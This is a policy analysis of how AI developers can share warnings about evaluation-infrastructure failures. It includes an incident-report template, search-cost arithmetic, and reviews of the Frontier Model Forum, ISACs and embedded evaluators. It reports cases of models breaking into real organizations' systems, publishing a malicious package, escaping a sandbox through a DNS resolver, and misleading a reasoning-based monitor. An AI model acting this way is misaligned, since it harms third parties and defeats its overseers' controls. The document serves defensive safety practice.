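The table is a template for such a report, filled in for a test range that was supposed to be offline but had internet access. The facts come from Anthropic's published account of its July incidents. The checks, the fix and the request for a reply are illustrative.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fault in one sentence | The safeguard that failed | A cybersecurity test range that Anthropic believed was offline had internet access. |
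| Who may have it | Vendors, software, versions, kinds of test | Anyone who uses Irregular's capture-the-flag environments, or who takes a vendor's word that a range is offline. |
| Expected and actual behavior | What should have happened and what did | The prompt said there was no internet access. Models got online and broke into the real systems of three organizations. |
| Cause | The fault and the missing safeguards | Developer and vendor misunderstood each other about internet access. Nobody had carefully tested the network paths before the runs. |
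| Frequency | Affected runs, runs searched, any clusters | 6 of 141,006 runs, 4 of them in one scenario. |
| Discovery | What found the fault and what missed it | A search of old transcripts found it. Earlier reviews of samples had missed it since at least April. |
| Check on current systems | Steps with a clear pass or fail | With no model running, try to reach a server you own from inside the range: by name, by numeric address, and through every proxy and package server. Also look up an outside domain name. If anything gets through, the range fails. |
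| Check on past runs | What to search for, and where | Search transcripts and network logs for public internet addresses that are not intended targets. Read every run that matches. |
| Fix | What changed and how to confirm it | Block all outgoing traffic except the connection to the model. Repeat the first check before every evaluation. |
| Unknowns | What could still change | Whether the search covered every affected environment, and why models discounted signs that their targets were real. |
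| Dates | Start, discovery, containment, warning | Earliest known incident in April. Tests stopped July 23, incidents identified July 24, vendor warned July 27. |
| Withheld | Categories of missing detail | Victims' names, credentials, most transcripts. |
| Reply requested | What the sender wants to hear | Which checks did you run, on how many environments and runs, and what did you find? |

The first check includes a domain-name lookup because of a later case. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, citing Fortune, that on September 20 an OpenAI agent found a way out of its sandbox through a DNS resolver, the service that translates domain names into numeric addresses. An engineer who tested a sandbox like that only by trying to open a web page could have concluded that it was sealed.

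Compare the table with an invented notice about the same event, in the style that companies often use:

> During a third-party cybersecurity evaluation, a configuration issue let a model interact with systems outside the intended scope. We have resolved the issue and strengthened our safeguards.

Even if the notice is accurate, a reader would not know which vendor was involved, that the "configuration issue" was an open network, or what to search for. An engineer would have to check everything, so would probably not check at all. The notice also protects the victims no better than the table, which leaves out their names too.

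### What existing formats record

Several public collections of AI incidents exist, but they were designed mostly for readers other than developers. The AI Incident Database, for example, archives harms and near harms. Each entry describes the event, names the alleged developer, deployer and injured parties, and links to news coverage. Researchers can use these entries to study how often a kind of harm occurs. But the entries seldom include the network settings, because press reports rarely do.

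The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the Anthropic case, titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*. Its AI-written summary correctly attributes the breach to misconfigured test environments, and its labels cover the industry, the type of harm and the people affected. The entry gives no further technical cause and no check that another developer could run. It also lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models' task was to break into a machine.

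The OECD has a common framework for reporting incidents, but a commentary on the OECD's own site says that its fields are necessary but not sufficient for security incidents. The commentary also warns against making everyone fill in security fields, because demands for detailed attack documentation have obscured what mattered in incidents that involved no attack. A common core with an optional technical supplement would address both problems. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes a standardized framework for mandatory and voluntary reports. A similar split would help there, because a company could send the core to a regulator and the supplement to its peers.

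AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is closer to what an engineer needs. It records weaknesses in particular models, datasets and systems, sorts them by type, and is meant to help developers avoid repeating mistakes. It could include a gameable grader if someone treated the benchmark as the vulnerable system. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, has an AI incident-sharing program that collects confidential submissions and gives contributors anonymized data. The program builds on ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems.

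A catalog of attacks is difficult to use here because nobody attacked Claude or Irregular. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI is the source. Security formats tend to assume a cybersecurity incident. For example, *Position* (2024) proposes a reporting scheme for AI security incidents, refined with feedback from twelve experts. It aims for machine-readable, reproducible reports, which would suit a competitor well, but it does not cover offensive uses of AI.

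SAFE comes closest to including a check. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that the exchange could turn confidential reports into reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations. A recipient could run a test or detection rule without first interpreting a narrative account. This is still only a draft.

### How much searching a precise warning saves

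Suppose a developer has heard only that models somewhere have attacked real systems, and decides to read a random sample of its own transcripts. Anthropic had six affected runs in 141,006, or about 4.3 per 100,000. If the developer's runs have the same rate, the chance that a sample of *n* runs contains at least one affected run is 1 − (1 − 0.000043)^*n*. That chance is about 35% for a sample of 10,000, and the developer would need to read about 70,000 transcripts to raise it to 95%.

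This calculation assumes that runs are independent and that the reader recognizes every affected run. Both assumptions are weak. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same scenario and hit the same organization, so the evidence is closer to three separate events than to six. Three events in 141,006 runs are compatible with an underlying rate of about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. A 95% chance of finding at least one affected run would require nearly 700,000 transcripts at the lower rate and about 50,000 at the higher rate. Another developer's rate could fall outside that range because it depends on which scenarios the developer runs. Because affected runs cluster, a developer who samples whole evaluations, with many similar runs in each, also learns less than the number of transcripts suggests.

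Detection is also imperfect, so a reviewer who recognizes only half of the affected runs needs a sample twice as large. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Finding every incident is also much harder than finding one affected run. A random sample of 10,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts would have had only about a 7% chance of including the run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package.

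Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the runs with possible internet access, and the agent missed the set that contained the fourth incident, so even a search of all 141,006 transcripts would not have revealed it. A report should therefore state how its author chose which runs to search, so that recipients can start with a wider selection.

In the wider search that followed, Anthropic first scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that matched, about 2% of the total. A rival that receives this search rule can skip reviewing about 98% of its own transcripts if its logs are similar.

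A precise warning saves even more work on current systems, because the reader can look for the open network instead of the rare attack. A model broke into a real system in about 4 of every 100,000 runs, but an engineer can test an environment for an open path in a few minutes, even if no model has ever used it. The warning therefore saves roughly the work of reading 70,000 transcripts, and the test is also more reliable. The advantage is smaller for a fault like the one in Artifactory, where there was no way out until agents found a new flaw. A report on that kind of fault can only identify the software and tasks that deserve closer watching.

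### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic published rules for every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. The rules are a good example of how to turn lessons into checks, including some lessons from a competitor. Anthropic credits OpenAI's disclosure with making clear that the sandbox itself needed hardening.

By default, cybersecurity tests must now run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection leads to the model, with the access keys stored outside the sandbox. Evaluators verify this before every evaluation. They also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape. Because trying to escape is risky, the model must stop and report if it succeeds, people supervise closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally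 inside a second sandbox. If an evaluation needs the internet, as AISI's did, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope behavior.

Evaluators must also confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents often look for another approach when the intended one cannot work. If a benchmark comes with a known-correct solution, the evaluator can run it and check whether the grader accepts it. This would catch a missing file or an offline target, though it would not show that every model can find the solution.

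Prompts must state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did. Under the rules, prompts should also give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, but a false claim gives the model a reason to think the real systems it sees are simulated. The evidence that this will help is mixed. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added signs that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 often went ahead in replays even after noting that its target might be real.

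Finally, evaluators must track the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, using a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise. When the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. The network data matter because Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor that relied on it. An evaluator could test this rule too, by staging a harmless violation and checking whether the run stops.

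Anthropic asked its partners to commit to these rules. The requirement to verify isolation before every evaluation would have exposed the fault behind the July incidents. A promise to keep the network closed would not have prevented them, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that it was open. The federal practices of October are much the same as these rules and include strict lists of permitted sites, clear instructions about scope, and tests of the controls before use.

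Anthropic also turned the incidents into a test for models, using a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that can't be solved within its scope. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, but they give a developer little reason to rely on the model's restraint if the network is open. A rival could build a similar task for its own models from the published description.

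### Measuring whether reports work

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists what happens after a report as one of seven design choices for any reporting system. A sharing scheme needs to measure this, because counting reports alone would reward companies for sending many trivial ones.

The time from discovery to warning is the easiest measure to collect. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to warn Irregular. According to Cybersecurity Dive, SAFE's draft would give members four business days to file a confidential report and 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure. Four business days from Anthropic's discovery would have ended on July 30, the day Anthropic published. AISI's test had already gone wrong by then, so this deadline would not have helped it.

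Reporting detection time and response time separately also helps. A Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Notifying the police faster would have saved days, while detecting the tip faster could have saved about two months. In the September 20 escape at OpenAI, by contrast, monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but people took two and a half hours to stop the training.

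The share of recipients who ran the check is more informative but harder to obtain, because companies that find nothing have little reason to reply. A scheme should ask every company to reply even if it finds nothing, and to report how many runs it searched. If a company finds no affected runs in a random sample of 10,000, its true rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000, about seven times Anthropic's. A clean result from a direct test of every network path would be much stronger evidence.

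The number of faults that recipients find indicates whether a report helped, but an increase may mean that people have finally started looking, and zero may mean that the fault was rare or that the check was poor. These explanations are easier to tell apart if recipients also report related faults that the check missed but they found by other means.

Repeat failures are the hardest to count because someone has to decide what qualifies as the same failure. Competitors should count missing safeguards rather than software flaws, since they are more likely to lack the same safeguard than to have the exact same flaw. Counting software flaws would make the two Artifactory flaws at OpenAI look like separate problems and the first fix look like a success, even though both flaws exposed the lack of a second barrier, which the first fix didn't add.

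## Choosing a channel

A developer that has written such a report can call a rival directly, tell a government institute, or publish. It can also go through an industry forum, a sector-wide center, or an evaluator that both companies use. These routes can be similar in speed. In July, Irregular's private warning reached OpenAI only a day before Anthropic published. The private warning was still more useful to OpenAI than the public one, because Irregular could tell OpenAI about the runs of OpenAI's own model.

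| Channel | Who learns | How fast | Sender's protection | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | The company that gets the call | Hours, if the caller knows whom to call | Whatever the two companies have agreed | Everyone else |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Unknown | Confidentiality and limits on use, under an unpublished agreement | Other developers, vendors, institutes |
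| Sector center | Its members | Unknown for AI, since the planned AI center was still a proposal in February 2026 | Depends on the center's rules | Non-members |
| Shared evaluator or vendor | Its other clients | Two days for Irregular to warn OpenAI after hearing from Anthropic | Confidentiality terms in contracts | Companies that don't use it |
| Government institute | The institute and anyone it tells | Six days from AISI's discovery to its call to OpenAI | Unclear in the US | Developers the institute doesn't contact |
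| Publication | Everyone, including attackers | About a day for OpenAI's first notice, five weeks more for its full report | None | Nobody, though early notices lack detail |

Direct contact should be the fastest route, yet none of the known warnings that summer went from one developer to another. The companies know how to reach each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's view that such tests work better when organizations compare notes. But a developer giving a warning has to guess who else has the fault. Direct contact also requires a link between every pair of companies, which means 15 links for six companies and 66 for twelve, while a central body needs one contact per company.

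Publication avoids the guessing, but a thorough account takes time. OpenAI's technical report ran to 38 pages and drew on the security company CrowdStrike as well as METR and Redwood, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The report appeared 36 days after the first announcement. A developer can spare its rivals most of that wait by describing the fault and how to check for it within days, then publishing the analysis later.

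### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs the only standing channel built specifically for competing developers of the most advanced models. When its founders launched it in July 2023, they asked it to set up trusted ways to share safety information. Before it had a formal agreement, it arranged for member companies' researchers to hear about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that Anthropic was publishing, and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

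In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement, which the Forum described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary, and it covers three categories, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page defines as follows:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that may compromise the safety, security or intended functionality of frontier models. The examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning and other attempts to bypass safeguards.
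- **Threats** of unauthorized access to frontier models or manipulation of them, such as information about likely attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy.

The Frontier Model Forum separately limits recipients to nine uses of the information: threat detection, safe development of models, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring systems, and assessments of a company's own vulnerabilities. In most cases, the use must also serve safety or security. A company that learned from a rival how to avoid a broken training task could presumably use that knowledge to make its model safer, but not just to raise its scores.

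In February 2026, the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that it had used the arrangement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for cyber and biological risks. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example that an outsider could check.

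The Forum also said in February that it planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this, and was exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. Starting with frontier companies would bring in a developer such as xAI well before a vendor such as Irregular, although in July Irregular was the company that knew which developers shared the fault.

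### Does a misconfigured test range fit?

Suppose an engineer at a member company discovers that a supposedly offline test range has internet access and wants to tell the other five members. The first category covers only faults that compromise a frontier model, and an open network endangers other people's systems without changing the model. The July escape by OpenAI's agents fits somewhat better, because they defeated a barrier and a sandbox could be called a safeguard. The models in Irregular's range had no barrier to bypass.

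The second category does not apply, since nobody tried to gain access to the model or manipulate it. The third applies if the model did something alarming. Anthropic could have reported that Claude broke into real companies, which is evidence about offensive cyber capability and autonomy, and mentioned the open network as background. But the open network is what a rival most needs to know about, and it would be a minor detail in that report. If the engineer finds the open network before any model has used it, there is no alarming behavior to report, so the near miss has no obvious category. A grader that rejects honest solutions fits these categories even less well.

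The permitted uses include model evaluations and "vulnerability assessments", and a company could check its own network under the latter. However, these rules apply to information a member has already received, so they don't widen what a member may send.

The six companies can read their own agreement broadly if they are willing, and they may already have done so. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. That counts as a threat only on a fairly broad reading of "unauthorized access", but all three companies had a commercial reason to read it broadly. Companies have no such incentive to stretch the agreement to cover embarrassing mistakes in their own test setups. The Forum also worked out the scope and the legal protections with its members'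 lawyers, so a cautious lawyer has grounds to block anything outside that scope.

The Forum could easily fix this by adding faults in testing and training environments to the examples in the first category and stating that near misses count. Until it does, members would be wise to get written confirmation from the Forum that both qualify before they have anything urgent to send.

### What outsiders cannot verify

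The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders know it only through the Forum's summaries. They can't tell how many items members have shared, whether one company does most of the sharing, how long a warning takes to reach an engineer, or what happens to a member that misuses information. They also can't tell whether any member has ever reported an evaluation-infrastructure failure. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because publishing a list of unfixed jailbreaks would be dangerous. But the Forum could publish counts by category and median delivery times without revealing anything about a particular flaw.

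Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the three developers whose models got online from Irregular's environments, had all signed the agreement. If Anthropic had used the channel on July 24, 2026, the other two could have started checking five days before Irregular called OpenAI. Anthropic's July 30 post does not list the Forum or its members among those the company had notified.

In early September, the Forum's Publications page listed nothing on the incidents. The newest item, dated July 31, was about AI agents and biological tools, and the most recent news item was the February progress update. In May the Forum had promised more lessons from its sharing work "over the coming months". The channel is private, so members may have used it heavily in August. But a company deciding whether to rely on the Forum has no public evidence that it helped in the one episode where it plainly could have.

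### Newer industry efforts

Three of the Forum's members were also talking separately. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety issues for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Three companies can move faster than six, so the separate talks don't necessarily show that the Forum's agreement had proved too narrow. Whatever the reason for the talks, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft may receive warnings later if the smaller group starts to share them internally first.

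Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance launched on July 27 with founding members including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Dell, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, according to RTHK's *Tech giants launch AI security alliance after attack* (2026). Members build and share open-source tools that security teams can inspect, change and run themselves. The alliance was formed out of frustration that Hugging Face had to use Chinese models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on American frontier models blocked the work.

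Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the alliance mostly a lobbying effort to present open models as safety tools while regulators consider limits on them. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which has lobbied for restrictions on open models. The suspicion is still reasonable, because Nvidia gains a lot if more companies run their own models. More important for choosing a channel, the alliance set out to share tools, and developers can't learn from a network-defense tool that a particular test range was open. SAFE, which Nvidia also backs, would come closer to sharing that kind of information if it gets beyond a draft.

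The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated November 9, 2026, promises shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and that it sets no deadlines. Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign. The call also names no recipient for the alerts, so signatories still have to do the hard part, deciding who receives them and how soon. Near misses appear to fall outside the promise.

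Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues that the Hugging Face incident should end the belief that voluntary industry initiatives can replace government oversight. That is a fair objection to any company that offers such initiatives as a substitute for regulation. But a mandatory report goes to a regulator, and a rival's engineers won't hear about the fault unless someone passes it on.

### The AI-ISAC and other government channels

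The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). An ISAC is a body through which companies in one sector exchange security information. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body.

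Progress on the AI-ISAC has been slow. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. Briefly's summary of the same story quotes Andersen calling the plan "a pre-decisional memo". CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported nothing newer in its July coverage of the center. Anyone choosing a channel should treat the AI-ISAC as unavailable until an official announces that it has opened.

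Even an open AI-ISAC might not suit this purpose. The plan describes a center for AI-related security threats to critical infrastructure, so its natural users would be power companies and hospitals worried about attackers. It would be an unusual place for a developer to report that its own test had attacked someone or that its grader was broken.

Existing centers have argued that the government should use them instead of a new one. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* makes that case for the information technology sector's center. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee in June that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. Both organizations run channels that a new center might compete with. The AI-ISAC's delays support the claim about speed but don't show how much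 the older centers have achieved. IT-ISAC's commentary discusses AI-driven threats, so it shares the AI-ISAC's focus on attackers.

One government channel is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry. Its January 2025 playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA does with that information (CISA, 2025). A break-in by a test model would qualify because the victim has suffered a cybersecurity incident, but an impossible evaluation task would not.

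Government institutes that test models are better placed to understand such a fault. AISI has already told OpenAI about the out-of-scope behavior in its July test. In the US, many developers have voluntary channels to CAISI, according to Meserole, who asked Congress to clarify when information that companies volunteer to agencies could become public. Until that is clear, a careful company will tell an agency less than it would tell a peer under contract. A new Homeland Security council for critical infrastructure has the same weakness. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the council lacks its predecessor's liability protections.

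### Evaluators as carriers of lessons

An outside evaluator can see the same fault at several companies, as Irregular did in July. METR has the widest view among the nonprofits. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the four companies' most capable internal models for the assessment.

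In October six METR staff began working at Anthropic with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require some redactions. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

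How much a rival learns depends on those redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. That reason would rarely apply to an open test network, since knowing about one doesn't help a rival build stronger models. Still, the right to redact covered any non-public information, so a company could use it to hide an embarrassing fault. METR could then disclose that a redaction had affected its findings, so rivals would at least know to ask about it.

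OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are tighter:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.
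- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted findings.
- **METR** will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed, and plans a separate assessment of the monitors.
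- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Transluce's restriction on internal models would matter a great deal for evaluation-infrastructure failures. Internal research models were behind both the Hugging Face break-in and one of Anthropic's incidents. Developers test their newest models before anyone outside can use them, so a faulty environment is likely to do the most damage before release. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates support it.

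None of the four assessments is mainly about the test environment. METR is the most likely to find a fault there, because it will read records of training and evaluation runs. The others might find one by accident, and much would then depend on whom they can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to others.

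In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms break Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. This limit is especially serious for infrastructure faults. In late May, individual OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet, and an assessor would have been more likely to hear about that in conversation than to find it in transcripts OpenAI had selected.

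Another problem is that delaying publication protects the company with the known fault but leaves rivals with the same fault exposed. Such delays are normal in computer security, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides for early warning to the developer of a flawed system, and it defines a security vulnerability partly by what malicious actors could do with it. But an open test range can do harm without a malicious actor, and other developers also need the early warning.

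An evaluator can pass some lessons between developers without breaking confidentiality. If its staff see an open network at one company, they can ask the next company how it tests its network without saying why. Evaluators also learn from public incidents. METR (2026) ran an initial scan of its own evaluations after the summer and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. A developer can also require evaluators to apply a lesson by contract, as Anthropic did with its August rules for outside evaluators. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* presents the rules as a response to third-party risk, but they may also benefit competitors, because an evaluator that hardens its sandbox for Anthropic has little reason to keep a weaker one for everyone else.

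An evaluator can send more specific warnings only if the contract already allows them. A developer could agree to let the evaluator send other clients a de-identified description of any environment fault within, say, three business days, unless the developer objects in writing and gives a reason. Negotiating that clause during an incident would take too long for the warning to be worth sending.

### Matching the channel to the fault

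A developer that finds an open network at a shared vendor should tell the vendor first, the same day, because the vendor can close the network for all its clients and knows who they are. The developer should then call anyone else who is testing the same model, which in July would have included AISI. A public notice with a check can follow as soon as the vendor has closed the network, to help companies that use other vendors and have made the same assumption.

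An unpatched flaw in commercial software, like the one in Artifactory, calls for more secrecy, because publishing even a hint could help attackers find it. The software's maker has to hear about it first. Other developers need a precaution they can take in the meantime, and a confidential channel such as the Forum is the right place to share it. The full account can wait until the maker has released a patch.

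Developers rarely need a confidential channel to report broken benchmark tasks. The maintainers of a benchmark such as ExploitGym can mark its impossible tasks for every user, including developers that belong to no forum and share no vendor. In a public report, the developer should withhold only the answers and, until the maintainers have fixed the grader, any trick for fooling it.

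## What the security information-sharing centers have achieved

The Frontier Model Forum has published almost nothing about the results of its channel, but competing companies in other industries have shared security information through similar arrangements, called information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), since 1999. Government auditors have reviewed these centers several times. Many companies value them enough to pay for them. But the evidence that they prevent harm is weak, and nearly all of it concerns outside attackers rather than a company's own mistakes.

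### Where the centers came from

In May 1998 President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, a policy for protecting the computer systems behind essential services such as banking, power and water. Private companies owned many of these systems, so the government depended on them to learn who was attacking and how. The directive, explained in a public white paper (Clinton Administration, 1998), encouraged industry to pool this knowledge through a center. NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications, described the planned center as a private body that would gather and analyze information about vulnerabilities, threats and intrusions, remove details such as the victim's name, and send the results to industry.

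The government left the design of the centers to the companies. Financial firms opened the first center in October 1999, and the telecommunications industry followed in January 2000. Nineteen companies in information technology, the sector closest to AI developers, announced their own center in January 2001, according to Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001). By July 2004 there were 15 centers, according to the U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004).

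### How a center works

A bank that discovers a break-in to its payment system can report it to the financial center, FS-ISAC, under its own name or anonymously. Analysts there judge how serious the threat is and whom it affects, then send an alert to the other members. Under the center's *Operating Rules*, the alert does not name the member that supplied the information. FS-ISAC also runs a separate forum for central banks and regulators and assures them in its *CERES Operating Rules* that submissions will pose "no competitive threat".

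In 2004 FS-ISAC ran a 24-hour watch desk, held a call about current threats every two weeks, and could get members onto a conference call within an hour of a crisis alert. It now offers automated feeds that members' security software can read and a confidential monthly meeting for security chiefs.

FS-ISAC introduced membership tiers, priced by the service members want, partly so that cost would not keep small firms out. The 2004 price list had five tiers, from free to $50,000 a year, with more information and analysis at the higher tiers. But the monthly meeting for security chiefs is open only to certain tiers, so a small firm can receive alerts without joining the most candid conversations.

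Centers also rehearse for emergencies. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security agreed to fund tabletop exercises for the financial, telecommunications and electricity centers. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imagined crisis. The financial center's exercise had a budget of $250,000.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

A company that shares sensitive information needs to control who else sees it, so centers use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of color labels that the sender attaches to the information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard. The right-hand column shows how each label would apply to a warning about an open network at a shared testing vendor.

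| Label | Who may receive the information | Effect on the warning |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals the sender gives it to | A security chief who hears it cannot tell the engineers who would run the check |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | Engineers can run the check but cannot discuss it with the vendor |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organization who need it | Clients can protect themselves, but the vendor still can't hear about it from the recipient |
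| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Other developers and evaluators can hear about it |
| CLEAR | Anyone | No restriction |

FS-ISAC's rules on AMBER are stricter than the standard, because members may not share AMBER or RED information with anyone outside the membership. If an AI center adopted a similar rule and vendors such as Irregular were not members, the sender would have to contact the vendor separately. Otherwise, every recipient would know about the open network, but none could ask the vendor to close it.

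FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* reserves RED for information whose misuse could damage, among other things, someone's privacy or reputation. A developer with an embarrassing mistake to report would therefore be tempted to choose RED, which makes the warning hardest to use. The developer would do better to split the report, labeling the check GREEN and the account of what the model did AMBER or RED.

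The labels work only if members respect them. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2001), an early study of 11 sharing organizations, found that groups punished violators by cutting off their access or asking their company to send a different representative. Other members also informally stopped including violators in sensitive conversations. The organizations said violations were rare, but they may not have detected all of them.

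### What the reviews measured

The 2001 study is the most useful review for anyone setting up a center, because it describes how competitors began talking to each other. Members feared that a leak could hurt their reputation, worry their customers or help a competitor. Their first meetings covered only broad topics that affected everyone, such as computer forensics, and members became more open as they got to know each other. All 11 organizations told GAO that trust took time and depended on personal relationships.

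One member said it had stopped a sophisticated break-in much faster because it had met the right contact at an internet provider through its group. Another said their employer had received hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of free advice in half a day, when other members discussed a system the employer was planning.

These are anecdotes from satisfied participants. GAO chose organizations experienced in sharing information, and only two of the 11 ran ISACs at the time. It did not compare the 11 with groups that had failed, so it could not establish whether their practices caused their success. Failed groups may also have held regular meetings and asked members to sign confidentiality agreements.

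For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), GAO interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies, including two ISACs, about sharing between companies and the government. Twenty of the 21 said that strong relationships helped. Thirteen complained of limited funding, ten of late information, and nine of information they couldn't act on. In one case of late information, the FBI warned election officials in March 2022 about attacks from October 2021.

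Participation in the government's voluntary programs was often tiny. CISA told GAO that it received very few voluntary incident reports. An Energy Department program that detects malicious activity on members' networks was available to more than 3,000 energy companies, and 68 took part. These results are discouraging, but they are weak evidence about whether one company would warn another, because a company may be wary of a government agency for reasons that don't apply to a peer.

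GAO also found that the government had not set measures of whether its sharing initiatives achieved anything. It recommended measuring outcomes, and the recommendation was still open as of GAO's late 2025 update. Audits of legal compliance can't substitute for such measures. The intelligence community's inspector general concluded in 2023, as GAO later noted, that agencies had shared threat information in a timely and adequate manner, yet that same year nearly half of the organizations GAO interviewed said that information arrived too late.

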